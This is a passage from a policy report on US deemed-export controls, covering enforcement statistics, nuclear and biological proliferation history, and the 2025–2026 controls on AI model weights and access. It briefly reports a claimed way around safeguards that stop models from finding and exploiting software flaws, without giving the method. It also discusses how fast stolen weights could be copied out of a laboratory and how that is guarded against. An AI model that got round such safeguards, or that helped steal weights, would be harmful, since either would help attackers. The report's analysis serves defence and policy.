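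For the same reason, the total can fall sharply without much change in the number of companies penalised. BIS completed 147 administrative actions in fiscal 2023, almost three times as many as in fiscal 2025. But the fiscal 2023 figure apparently includes 102 denial orders after convictions and 35 temporary denial orders, which leaves about ten other actions. Convictions rose from 36 in fiscal 2020 to 50 in fiscal 2021, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*, and to 67 in fiscal 2023. Without a similar count for those years, it is unclear whether technology cases rose too.

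Dollar totals are even less useful for this purpose. BIS imposed about $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, and Cadence's $95 million penalty made up 88 per cent of that.

The tables list no deemed exports, but BIS may have found some. Many descriptions are only a few words long, and BIS does not describe the 455 warning letters it sent that year. No BIS table includes penalties that the State Department imposes under the arms rules, such as those for Boeing's 199 violations and RTX's 750, which the companies settled in 2024.

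The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications of all kinds in calendar 2025, but its annual report does not say how many were for deemed exports. Its separate statistics on deemed-export licences cover 2018 to 2022. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China Report Says* explains that since October 2022 companies have not needed a licence to release certain advanced chip technology to Chinese nationals in the United States. Later totals would therefore be hard to compare with earlier ones, because a fall in licences could result from the rule change rather than from employers ignoring the rules.

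### Why there is no detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all illegal transfers that the authorities discover. It is related to the number of cases by a simple equation:

cases caught = violations × detection rate

The number of cases caught is public, at least roughly, but the total number of violations and the share caught are unknown. Fourteen cases could mean there were 14 violations and the authorities caught them all, or there were 14,000 and they caught one in a thousand.

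The visa figures can show how much depends on the missing number. Suppose that some fraction of the 1.05 million visas led to one illegal release each, and treat each of the 14 fined companies as one release caught:

| Visas leading to an illegal release | Violations | Detection rate with 14 caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,500 | 0.13 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,050 | 1.3 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 105 | 13 per cent |
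| 1 in 75,000 | 14 | 100 per cent |

These fractions are hypothetical. The published figures are consistent with every row, even though the rate in the last column ranges from almost zero to 100%.

Even the comparison between 14 companies and 1.05 million visas is rough, because one company can make hundreds of illegal releases and one employee can receive several. Some releases also go to students, visitors and business partners, who do not hold these visas. The fines covered nationals of 25 countries, while GAO counted visas for only 13.

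The dates of the fines and the violations do not match either. Intevac, for example, settled seven years after its first illegal release. Some of the companies fined in fiscal 2004 probably broke the rules in the 1990s or soon after, and some violations from 2009 would not have led to a fine until well into the 2010s.

Estimating the detection rate requires finding violations without relying on tips or confessions. Auditors could pick employers at random, check what their foreign staff had seen, and work out how often a required licence was missing. GAO recommended something similar in 2011, when it asked Commerce to assess how many specialty-visa holders from countries of concern should have been covered by a deemed-export licence. Commerce agreed. With a random sample and honest records, such a study could give a fair estimate of unlicensed releases inside companies, though it would miss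 most of what people say after they leave.

BIS does something similar for goods through end-use checks, in which officials verify a foreign buyer or confirm that an item is being used as authorised. It completed 1,509 of these checks in fiscal 2023, and a quarter led to follow-up action, such as refusing a licence or opening an investigation. That share isn't a violation rate, because BIS doesn't choose its checks at random and some of the buyers were merely hard to verify. Officials can visit a factory to look for a machine, but a visit can't establish who has since learned what an engineer explained.

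### South Korea, the EU and Britain

South Korea's police publish a yearly count of technology leaks. They reported 27 cases of leaks abroad in 2024, up from nine in 2021, and 20 of the 27 involved China. Including leaks between South Korean companies, the 2024 total was 123. South Korea has a far smaller economy than the United States, but its police recorded more leaks abroad in that one year than the number of American companies Commerce fined for deemed exports in six years.

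South Korea's police mostly apply laws against stealing trade secrets and protected industrial technology, so their cases usually have a victim with a reason to complain, as the TSMC case did. Many American deemed-export cases have no such victim, because the employer showed the technology to its own staff. The gap between the two countries therefore doesn't show that South Korea's police are several times better at detection. A fairer comparison would include American trade-secret prosecutions, many of which the FBI investigates without BIS.

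South Korea's rising numbers also have several possible explanations. Leaks may have tripled between 2021 and 2024, companies may have become more willing to report them, or the police may have put more effort into finding them. The police count only the cases they find, so a detection rate can't be calculated from their figures either.

Each EU member state prosecutes its own cases, and there appears to be no EU-wide count of prosecutions for intangible transfers. Bauer and Bromley knew of no such prosecution by the end of 2019. The later Dutch case against a former ASML engineer rested on sanctions against Russia, not on the ordinary dual-use rules.

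British figures are also hard to interpret, because the tax and customs authority, HMRC, can accept a payment from an exporter instead of prosecuting. A count of British prosecutions would miss these settlements. HMRC has usually announced them without naming the company, and the announcements are so brief that a reader often cannot tell whether the exporter shipped a machine or emailed the drawings for it.

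### Few violations, poor detection or leniency?

The counts may be low because violations are rare, because the authorities miss most of them, or because the authorities learn of many but punish few. All three probably contribute, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Violations are certainly rarer than you would guess from the large numbers of visas and foreign students, because most foreign staff and students never need a licence and the exemptions allow a great deal of sharing. Officials told GAO that foreign governments mainly seek research outside the controls. If so, much of what worries those officials is not a violation.

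But violations are probably not rare everywhere. Boeing and RTX, which have large compliance departments, disclosed almost 950 between them. These violations fell under the arms rules and built up over several years, so they can't be added to the Commerce figures, but they show that a company can break the rules hundreds of times before the public hears of it. A small company with no compliance staff may well break the rules less often, since it has less controlled technology, but it is also much less likely to notice when it does.

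The audits give good reason to think detection is poor. Commerce cut back its visa screening, did not regularly inspect licence holders, and abandoned its monitoring programme after two years. It also planned to contact about 300 companies and universities about deemed exports in fiscal 2007 and 2008 but reached only about 11 per cent of them. FBI officials told GAO that the San Francisco Bay Area alone had nearly 500 biotechnology companies, most of them small or medium-sized. Many such firms did not know the rule existed, so they were unlikely to report their own violations.

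These findings are old, and BIS has grown since. *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that it had 585 positions in fiscal 2024, although that includes licensing and other work as well as enforcement. Much of the bureau's enforcement still depends on having an object to inspect. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks, nearly all after a shipment, and reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures.

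Leniency explains another part of the shortfall. Self-disclosures rarely end in fines, and BIS sent 455 warning letters in fiscal 2025, about 41 for every settlement. BIS does not say how many of the letters concerned technology, but if one in 20 did, that would be about 23 letters, compared with one technology settlement. The published cases could therefore leave out most of the technology violations that officials already know about.

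But officials can only be lenient about violations they have discovered, and they rarely discover advice that someone gives in person. Poor detection is therefore the most convincing explanation for the lack of cases involving such advice. Leniency may matter just as much as poor detection when the transfer involves files on company servers, because those transfers leave records that an employer can search.

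A rise in published cases would be equally hard to interpret. If BIS hired more agents, or replaced some of its warning letters with fines, the count would go up even if engineers were sharing no more controlled know-how than before.

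## Do the controls work even if few violators are caught?

Export controls can work even if few violators are penalised. They succeed when an engineer decides not to email her drawings, or when a foreign weapons programme that already has the drawings loses several years because nobody will come and explain them. Enforcement statistics record neither outcome, so the evidence has to come from how companies behave and from the history of programmes that obtained secret designs.

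### Compliance without prosecutions

Large exporters risk more than a fine. A defence company applies for licences all the time and sells mostly to governments, so it needs officials to trust it. This helps explain why Boeing and RTX reported almost 950 violations, many of which the State Department might never have found. Bromley and Maletta think controls on intangible transfers depend heavily on such self-regulation.

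However, relatively few companies seem to take part. Three companies submitted 54 per cent of deemed-export applications in the mid-2000s, according to the Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007). The committee, which the Commerce Secretary had set up to review the rule, was made up of executives, academics and former officials. They thought that many organisations either did not know about the rule or had found ways to work without coming under it. Some of those ways may be what regulators want. If a manager keeps a foreign engineer away from controlled drawings, the rule has prevented a transfer, though it does not appear in any record of applications or penalties.

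Officials can also stop open cooperation by refusing a licence. Over five years they rejected only 24 of about 4,500 deemed-export applications, or roughly one in 190. This rate understates the effect of licensing, because a company that expects a refusal has little reason to apply.

The effect of refusal is easier to see when it covers a whole country. After Western states imposed an arms embargo on China in 1989, China could no longer buy complete weapon systems from them. According to Bromley and Maletta, it turned instead to dual-use technology, which it obtained through scientific exchanges, foreign investment and industrial espionage. They believe its armed forces gained from this, particularly in propulsion, helicopters and radar.

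A recipient who has to hide what he is doing also learns more slowly. In the 1970s the Chinese company Xian Aero-Engine arranged to assemble Rolls-Royce's Spey jet engine, hoping to learn enough to build its own version. Rolls-Royce offered training and assistance, but Xian was reluctant to tell Rolls-Royce what it was doing, which made the help hard to use. Xian also built too few engines to get much practice, and it never mastered the technology. It had bought the engine openly, so fear of prosecution does not explain its reluctance. Someone who receives know-how illegally has even more reason to avoid asking questions.

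### Would the fines deter anyone?

In the simplest model of deterrence, a company breaks a rule whenever it expects to gain more than it loses. It obeys if:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the violation

The 14 companies that Commerce fined for deemed exports from fiscal 2004 to 2009 paid about $2.3 million in total, by GAO's count, an average of about $164,000 each. The chance of being caught is unknown, so the table uses two unrounded rates from the illustration based on visa numbers.

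| Chance of being caught | Expected fine | Fine needed to deter a gain of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 per cent | About $2,200 | About $75 million |
| 13 per cent | About $22,000 | About $7.5 million |

Even the higher expected fine is small compared with the cost of obeying. If a firm pays an engineer $200,000 a year and has no other work for her during a two-month wait for a licence, the wait costs it about $33,000 in salary alone. A firm that cared only about fines would let her start without waiting for the licence.

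Companies that are caught can also lose their export rights, as roughly one in 15 did in GAO's figures. At that rate, a company whose export business is worth $50 million to it, and which has a 1.3 per cent chance of being caught, would face an expected loss from a ban of about $44,000, or 20 times the expected fine. A defence company could also lose government contracts worth far more.

Prison matters more than fines to employees, who would not normally pay their employer's fine. Roth and Sun both went to prison, but for breaking the arms rules rather than the dual-use rules. According to the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, only one deemed-export case under the dual-use rules had ever gone to trial by 2006, partly because such violations are hard to prove.

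The model also applies only if the company knows the rule and has some idea of the odds of being caught. The penalty for making a deemed export cannot deter a small biotechnology firm that has never heard of deemed exports. The odds differ greatly between violations, so fines and prison probably deter people least from passing on know-how in conversation.

Someone who plans to leave the country for good has less to fear from these penalties, as the best-known leak of nuclear know-how illustrates.

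### Khan's centrifuges

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium gas very fast to separate the isotope used in power stations and bombs. In the early 1970s Urenco, a joint British, Dutch and West German enterprise, was developing some of the most advanced models. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for FDO, a Dutch contractor to the project.

*Part 1* (2021), an online history of the affair, notes that the United States had urged the Netherlands in the 1960s to classify centrifuge technology, partly in case a foreigner gained access to the designs. FDO nevertheless hired Khan to work on documents classified up to secret. Concerns about him emerged only in 1975, the year he left for Pakistan.

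It took far longer to establish what Khan had learned. Dutch investigators worked on the case from 1975 to 1980. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that evidence from Iran and Libya in 2003 and 2004 supported their findings, and that he is now thought to have obtained design information on a variety of Urenco machines.

Besides having blueprints, Khan had worked on the technology and knew which companies made the parts, and he built a clandestine network to buy them. From the late 1980s the network also sold to other countries. Iran appears to have been its first major customer, in 1987, and admitted to receiving centrifuge designs and sample machines. Libya ordered much more. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear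 weapons.

Pakistan built an enrichment industry with Khan's knowledge, while Libya got very little from it. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the equipment without constant help from the supplier. He also thinks the Chinese bomb design, which reportedly reached Pakistan in 1982 with enough enriched uranium for two bombs, barely sped up Pakistan's programme. That judgement relies on news reports about a secret programme, so it is less certain than the contrast between Pakistan and Libya.

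After the network collapsed, prosecutors in eight countries charged about 15 people, and sentences ranged from fines to seven years in prison. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, noted that the authorities had arrested many of the suppliers or put them out of business, but that the centrifuge designs and know-how were still a concern. It also thought that Iran and North Korea might by then be able to enrich uranium on an industrial scale with little further help.

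### Copying the first bomb

The nuclear weapons programmes of the 1940s are a better test of what a recipient can do with documents alone, because two countries tried to copy the same American design. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, studied both attempts and interviewed American weapons designers. MacKenzie reprints their study in *Knowing Machines*.

In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb that the United States used on Nagasaki. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided that copying it would be safer than relying on his own team's design. Although the Soviet Union gave the project top priority, it took four years after receiving the documents to test its first bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent theirs.

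Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. He had first asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. The physicists struggled most with engineering problems, such as casting large blocks of explosive without flaws and setting them off at exactly the same moment.

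Britain had the advantage that more than 20 of its scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. After the war they helped to write a manual from memory. They knew what the finished bomb should look like but not always how to make the parts. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Their explosive charges shrank unevenly in the moulds, and they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The British took five years and changed the core of the design twice.

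These delays had other causes too. Both countries had to build an industry to produce plutonium, and British ministries were slow to release skilled staff. Fuchs's documents also saved the Soviet team some work by letting it pursue fewer approaches at once. MacKenzie mentions another difficulty for the theory, which is that every country's first test apparently succeeded. If unwritten skill were essential and hard to recreate, one would expect some failures.

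The failures were in the United States, at Livermore, a second weapons laboratory founded in 1952. Its scientists had access to the data and diagrams from Los Alamos, but their first two bombs failed, and one left its test tower standing. Livermore was trying out an unfamiliar material rather than copying a proven bomb, so its failures are better evidence that new designs are difficult than that copying is.

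In the 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Their evidence supports the modest claim that a detailed description saved a capable state some work, but that it still needed several years and a large engineering effort.

### Biological weapons

Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that biological weapons are hard to copy even though microbes can multiply themselves. Drawing on the Soviet and American programmes, she found that collecting the right information and expertise was not enough to produce a weapon. Success also depended on intangible factors, including how well knowledge spread among the people doing the work. Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), a book with the same title, concludes that such programmes were slow and expensive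 and rarely met expectations, however much their governments spent.

*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan, supports her. It attributes much of what the plant could do to the experience of its staff, which outsiders could not replace with recipes and equipment. That makes such people worth recruiting, and after the Soviet collapse, Western governments worried that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. Dennis gives a possible nuclear example, in which Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers how to make fast-acting detonators.

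Ouagrham-Gormley also found that secrecy held back covert programmes by restricting the flow of knowledge inside them. If export controls force a programme into hiding, they may slow it even when nobody is arrested. But export controls are only partly responsible for this secrecy. The Soviet programme, for example, had to hide because a 1972 treaty banned biological weapons.

Skills that only a few people have can also become routine. Dennis describes how laboratories once relied on a technician with "golden hands" for PCR, a method of copying DNA, but now buy a machine. In 2014 Nature's *The trouble with replication* discussed British research suggesting that unwritten skill might be becoming less of a barrier in biology.

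Some of the training needed to develop weapons was never secret. Rihab Taha, who led Iraq's biological weapons programme in the late 1980s, had studied plant diseases for a doctorate at the University of East Anglia. Bromley and Maletta say it is unclear whether Iraq sent her there with weapons work in mind. Export controls would probably not have stopped her from studying there, because ordinary university teaching is largely exempt.

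### Could states manage without leaked designs?

All this suggests that states need skilled people as well as documents, though not necessarily foreign ones. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

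Kemp said in *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview about the research, that technology was once a real barrier but gradually stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing tools improved. More than a dozen countries, including Italy and Sweden, developed centrifuges independently. He thinks governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons. Jenkins observes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American experts have argued since 1945 over whether to restrict technology or change those motives.

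*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a summary of a technical presentation, nearly contradicts Kemp, stating that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. The disagreement matters because these are the countries that most worried other governments.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A government in a hurry may buy designs and parts that its engineers could have developed eventually, so the purchases do not prove that it had no alternative. Kemp's evidence concerns a fairly simple machine. Even if a country could build one unaided, a leaked design for a better machine might still save it years. Kemp also accepts that some governments, such as Libya's and possibly Iraq's, cannot run a research programme well, and says that restricting technology can make such weaknesses worse.

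Bromley and Maletta reached a similar middle position after reviewing nuclear, biological and conventional weapons. They concluded that software and technical data played an important part in the spread of weapons, but often had limited effect without skilled people. Even data and people together often achieved less without controlled goods. Bromley and Maletta warned that these effects are hard to separate, since most programmes obtained some of all three.

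On this evidence, controls on know-how can delay a determined state but will rarely stop it. The delay is longer when the recipient also lacks experienced staff and specialised equipment, and shorter as a technology ages and its equipment becomes common. How long controls could delay a state in AI depends partly on how much of model training relies on tacit knowledge. Dennis argues that even a delay is valuable because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work.

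### The costs of licensing

To achieve this delay, the deemed-export rule burdens employers who obey it with paperwork, waiting and lost recruits. FreightWaves' *Committee begins tackling U.S. deemed export policy* reports that companies and universities feared their research would suffer without knowledgeable foreigners, so they protested against the stricter rule that Commerce dropped in 2006. The department then set up its advisory committee, led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin.

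The Deemed Export Advisory Committee concluded in December 2007 that the system no longer served its purpose. It argued that even a perfectly enforced American rule would keep little from an enemy, because most of the technology was available elsewhere. It also thought the control list, which included police handcuffs and mass-market computers, was far too long. When officials once asked companies to propose a shorter list, the combined proposals ran to more than 600 pages, because no company would accept that its own technology wasn't critical.

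Some of the committee's criticisms were about gaps in the controls. The nationality test took no account of where people had grown up. Two visitors could each learn three of the six activities in the legal definition of "use" and then pool their knowledge, without either needing a licence.

It worried most that the rule would isolate American research. Foreign citizens were earning two-thirds of engineering doctorates at American universities. A company that could not move staff and ideas freely between its laboratories might do the research abroad. In 2008 Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased* reported that stricter enforcement since 2001 had burdened universities and complicated the hiring of foreign-born scientists and engineers.

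Companies still complain about this. In July 2026 the US-China Business Council, which represents American firms doing business in China, surveyed 31 companies. Zheng reports in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* that 35 per cent cited delays to deemed-export licences. That is about seven companies, since only 20 seem to have answered the question. Some described unjustified refusals, difficulty recruiting foreigners and trouble staffing research projects.

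Official figures confirm that licensing has slowed. According to Zheng, the average processing time for all export licences rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025, although officials processed nearly 20 per cent fewer applications. There is no separate average for deemed exports, and nobody appears to have counted the foreign researchers whom American employers turned away or who never applied. The council's members want faster licences and chose to answer the survey, so their complaints are better evidence that a problem exists than of its size.

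### The case for keeping the rule

Defenders of the rule reply that the threat is real. GAO cited unclassified intelligence reports and law enforcement officials who said foreign businessmen, scientists and engineers had gained unauthorised access to controlled technology in the United States. Intelligence and Pentagon officials also argued for tough controls before the advisory committee, which received its first secret briefing in July 2007. Augustine said the members would examine the evidence closely before accepting it, according to the trade newsletter WTTL (*DEAC Will Question Arguments for Tough Deemed Export Controls*, 2007). Outsiders cannot examine much of this evidence because it is still secret.

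The argument that an enemy could get the technology elsewhere is also weakest for the most important technologies. If only two or three companies in the world can carry out a process, a control on one of them may make a big difference. The committee accepted this and wanted higher barriers around a small number of technologies with serious military uses. It also wanted broader checks on people that considered where they were born and had lived.

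The critics could not agree on a replacement. In February 2008, the NFTC, a trade association, and 11 other business groups questioned whether the committee's proposals were practical (NFTC 2008). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which has kept its nationality test, said that the rules should keep sensitive technology from adversaries while leaving the American economy the most innovative in the world.

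Defenders can also point out that officials approve nearly every application they decide, so the rule delays far more people than it excludes. Critics might ask what the rule achieves if almost everyone is approved. The best answer is that a licence lets officials set security conditions, though Commerce has a poor record of checking that employers follow them.

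## Can export controls keep model weights from spreading?

Libya got very little from Khan's centrifuges because it lacked people who could make them work. Someone who stole a model's weights could use them immediately and would need their own experts only to train the next model.

Weights are also easier to guard than know-how. A laboratory can list every copy, encrypt it, limit who may open it and log each time someone does, but it can't do any of this with what its engineers remember. If export controls can work for any intangible technology, they should work for weights. The United States has put weights on its control list once, for 22 months, and officials never enforced the entry.

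### Entry 4E091

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also created entry 4E091, the first on the Commerce Control List for model weights. According to a summary on JD Supra, a website for law firms' briefings, the entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more individual arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers.

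The Bureau chose to control the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish the basic design and supporting code, and rivals can work out much of the rest, but training a new set of weights may be far harder. The Bureau also pointed out that a thief could copy weights and instantly send them anywhere in the world. It worried that the most advanced models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and support powerful cyberattacks.

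The rule required a licence to send covered weights to any country, with exceptions for 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Companies based in those countries or in the United States could also keep weights in most other countries, as long as the building that held them met certain security guidelines. An American company could therefore have stored its model in India without applying for a licence, but not in China.

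The rule also covered some models that no American had worked on. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that the rule applied to weights trained abroad on controlled American chips. A Brazilian company that trained such a model in São Paulo would have needed a licence to send the weights to Argentina. If a customer from outside the partner countries rented computers to train a model of this size, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

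Two large exemptions limited the control. Developers could still publish weights for anyone to download, and foreign customers could still use closed models through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends a question to the developer's server and gets an answer back, while the weights stay on the server. A White House summary from the time also listed an exemption for closed models weaker than the best open ones.

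### Two days before the deadline

Exporters were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce it, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains.

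Entry 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule. Her question mattered because the Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject the rule by a special procedure.

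Commerce replied that it had only told the public how it meant to use its discretion. GAO's decision of 12 May 2026, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, rejected this argument. GAO reasoned that the announcement applied to everyone under the regulations, governed their future conduct and suspended duties they would otherwise have had, including the duty to get permission before exporting covered weights. GAO concluded that the announcement was therefore a rule that Commerce should have submitted. It agreed with Commerce, however, that the planned rescission was not yet final and so not ready for review.

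GAO cannot make an agency comply, and the decision changed little in practice. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, BIS had not sent the announcement to Congress or said whether it would. A company that exported covered weights without a licence was therefore still violating the regulation, although officials had publicly promised not to enforce it.

The formal repeal took another six months. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). By the summer it was aiming for the end of September, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports. BIS missed that date too and repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states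 that the rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed entry 4E091, although a few of the old rule's provisions on chips survive.

As of early December 2026, no new entry for weights appears to have replaced it. Closed weights held in the United States are probably still subject to the EAR, but they need no licence for most destinations because they have no entry of their own. The rules on dangerous recipients still apply, so a developer that sent its weights to the Chinese military university in the Cadence case would need a licence, because the university is on the Entity List.

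### A ban by letter

For 18 days in June 2026, the United States controlled two AI models far more strictly than entry 4E091 would have. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials had reportedly heard of a way around the safeguards that stopped users from using the models to find and exploit software flaws, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

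Anthropic could not identify its foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the government's letter gave no details of the danger, that it had seen the method used only to find a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the risk, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge.

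Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, notifying a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department sends such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, usually naming particular buyers, but the breadth of this one is unprecedented.

The letter also controlled access to models, whereas entry 4E091 of the AI Diffusion Rule had controlled only the weights. The letter treated using a model through an API as an export, even though the customer never receives the file. BIS had taken the opposite view for years. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that several BIS opinions did not count letting foreigners use software on an American server as an export if they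 could not download it. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS did not already have it. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

The government relaxed the order for Mythos on 26 June by exempting some trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

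The order applied the deemed-export rule on a scale it wasn't designed for. An employer can check the passports of everyone in an engineering office before showing them a drawing, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can't easily do the same. As a result, a rule that restricts only foreigners' access led to a shutdown for Americans as well.

### What 10²⁶ operations measures

A threshold based on operations has one great advantage, which is that a developer can work out in advance whether a model will meet it. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

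training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and uses all of them for every token (a word or part of a word). Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations, just enough to fall under entry 4E091. But many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If this one used a twentieth, its training would take about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The file would be just as large and the model might be nearly as good, but the developer could have exported it without a licence.

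The threshold also becomes a worse guide to capability over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need far fewer within a few years:

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability |
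|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

Officials would have to divide the threshold by six every year to keep the same capability under control. Each cut would cover more developers, including small firms and university laboratories, whose models would by then be well behind the best. An unchanged threshold would cover only models that used unusually large amounts of computing, whether or not those were the most dangerous.

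Sixfold is an average, and progress on any particular skill could be faster or slower. But evidence from one leading developer suggests that the threshold was already out of date by 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some at the frontier when they came out. Entry 4E091 would not have covered them even if officials had enforced it. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's computing had typically been too high. Regulators therefore could not have worked out from published information which models the entry covered, and would have had to ask developers.

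The June letter avoided the problem by naming the models, but other developers can't tell from it whether their own models would be restricted. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish them in a temporary category of the control list. Any such list would have to describe what a model can do, and officials would need reliable tests of those capabilities to tell who needs a licence.

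Better efficiency also weakens controls on chips. When BIS repealed entry 4E091, it began to require a licence for chips going to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip from 2022. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, these would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only about three and a half months to perform 2.8 × 10²⁴, the figure for two years from now.

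This helps a developer less if it wants to match the current frontier, because its rivals become more efficient too. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad.

### Guarding a terabyte

Export licensing does little to prevent the theft of model weights, because thieves don't apply for licences. Whether they succeed depends mainly on how well the laboratory secures its computers.

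The size of the file gives the laboratory some help. A trillion weights at one byte each make a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The time needed to send it depends on the speed of the connection:

| Speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days |

On an open network, someone could copy the weights out overnight at a gigabit per second, the speed of a good home connection. If the laboratory limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, the same transfer takes days or months. This limit need not interfere much with normal work, because a model's answers are small. A thousand words of text take up about six kilobytes, so one megabyte per second is enough to send about 170 answers of that length every second. But a popular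 service sends more than that, so it has to spread its traffic over many machines and watch all of them.

Slowing a transfer helps only if somebody notices it and acts. RTX's security team, for example, dismissed the alert about a laptop in Russia. Limiting network speed also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so the laboratory has to control physical access to the machines.

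The best-known standard for this work is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It defines five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should stop. A laboratory at level one should keep out amateurs. At level three it should withstand criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and at level five it should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The report recommends keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access to them, and hiring experts to test the defences.

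Laboratories' published policies suggest that their security is somewhere in the middle of this scale. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security for its strongest model, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that a second person must approve access to the weights. It designed these measures to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but not the most sophisticated state attackers or some insiders. When the company revised its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that level five was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. No leading laboratory appears to have publicly claimed that it has reached that level. Outsiders cannot check these accounts in much detail, because a full description of a laboratory's defences would help attackers.

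Export rules could support such security in one limited way. The AI Diffusion Rule made secure storage a condition for keeping weights in many foreign countries without a licence. That condition ended with the rule, and it never applied to weights stored in the United States, where a thief might steal the same file.

### Weights that anyone can download

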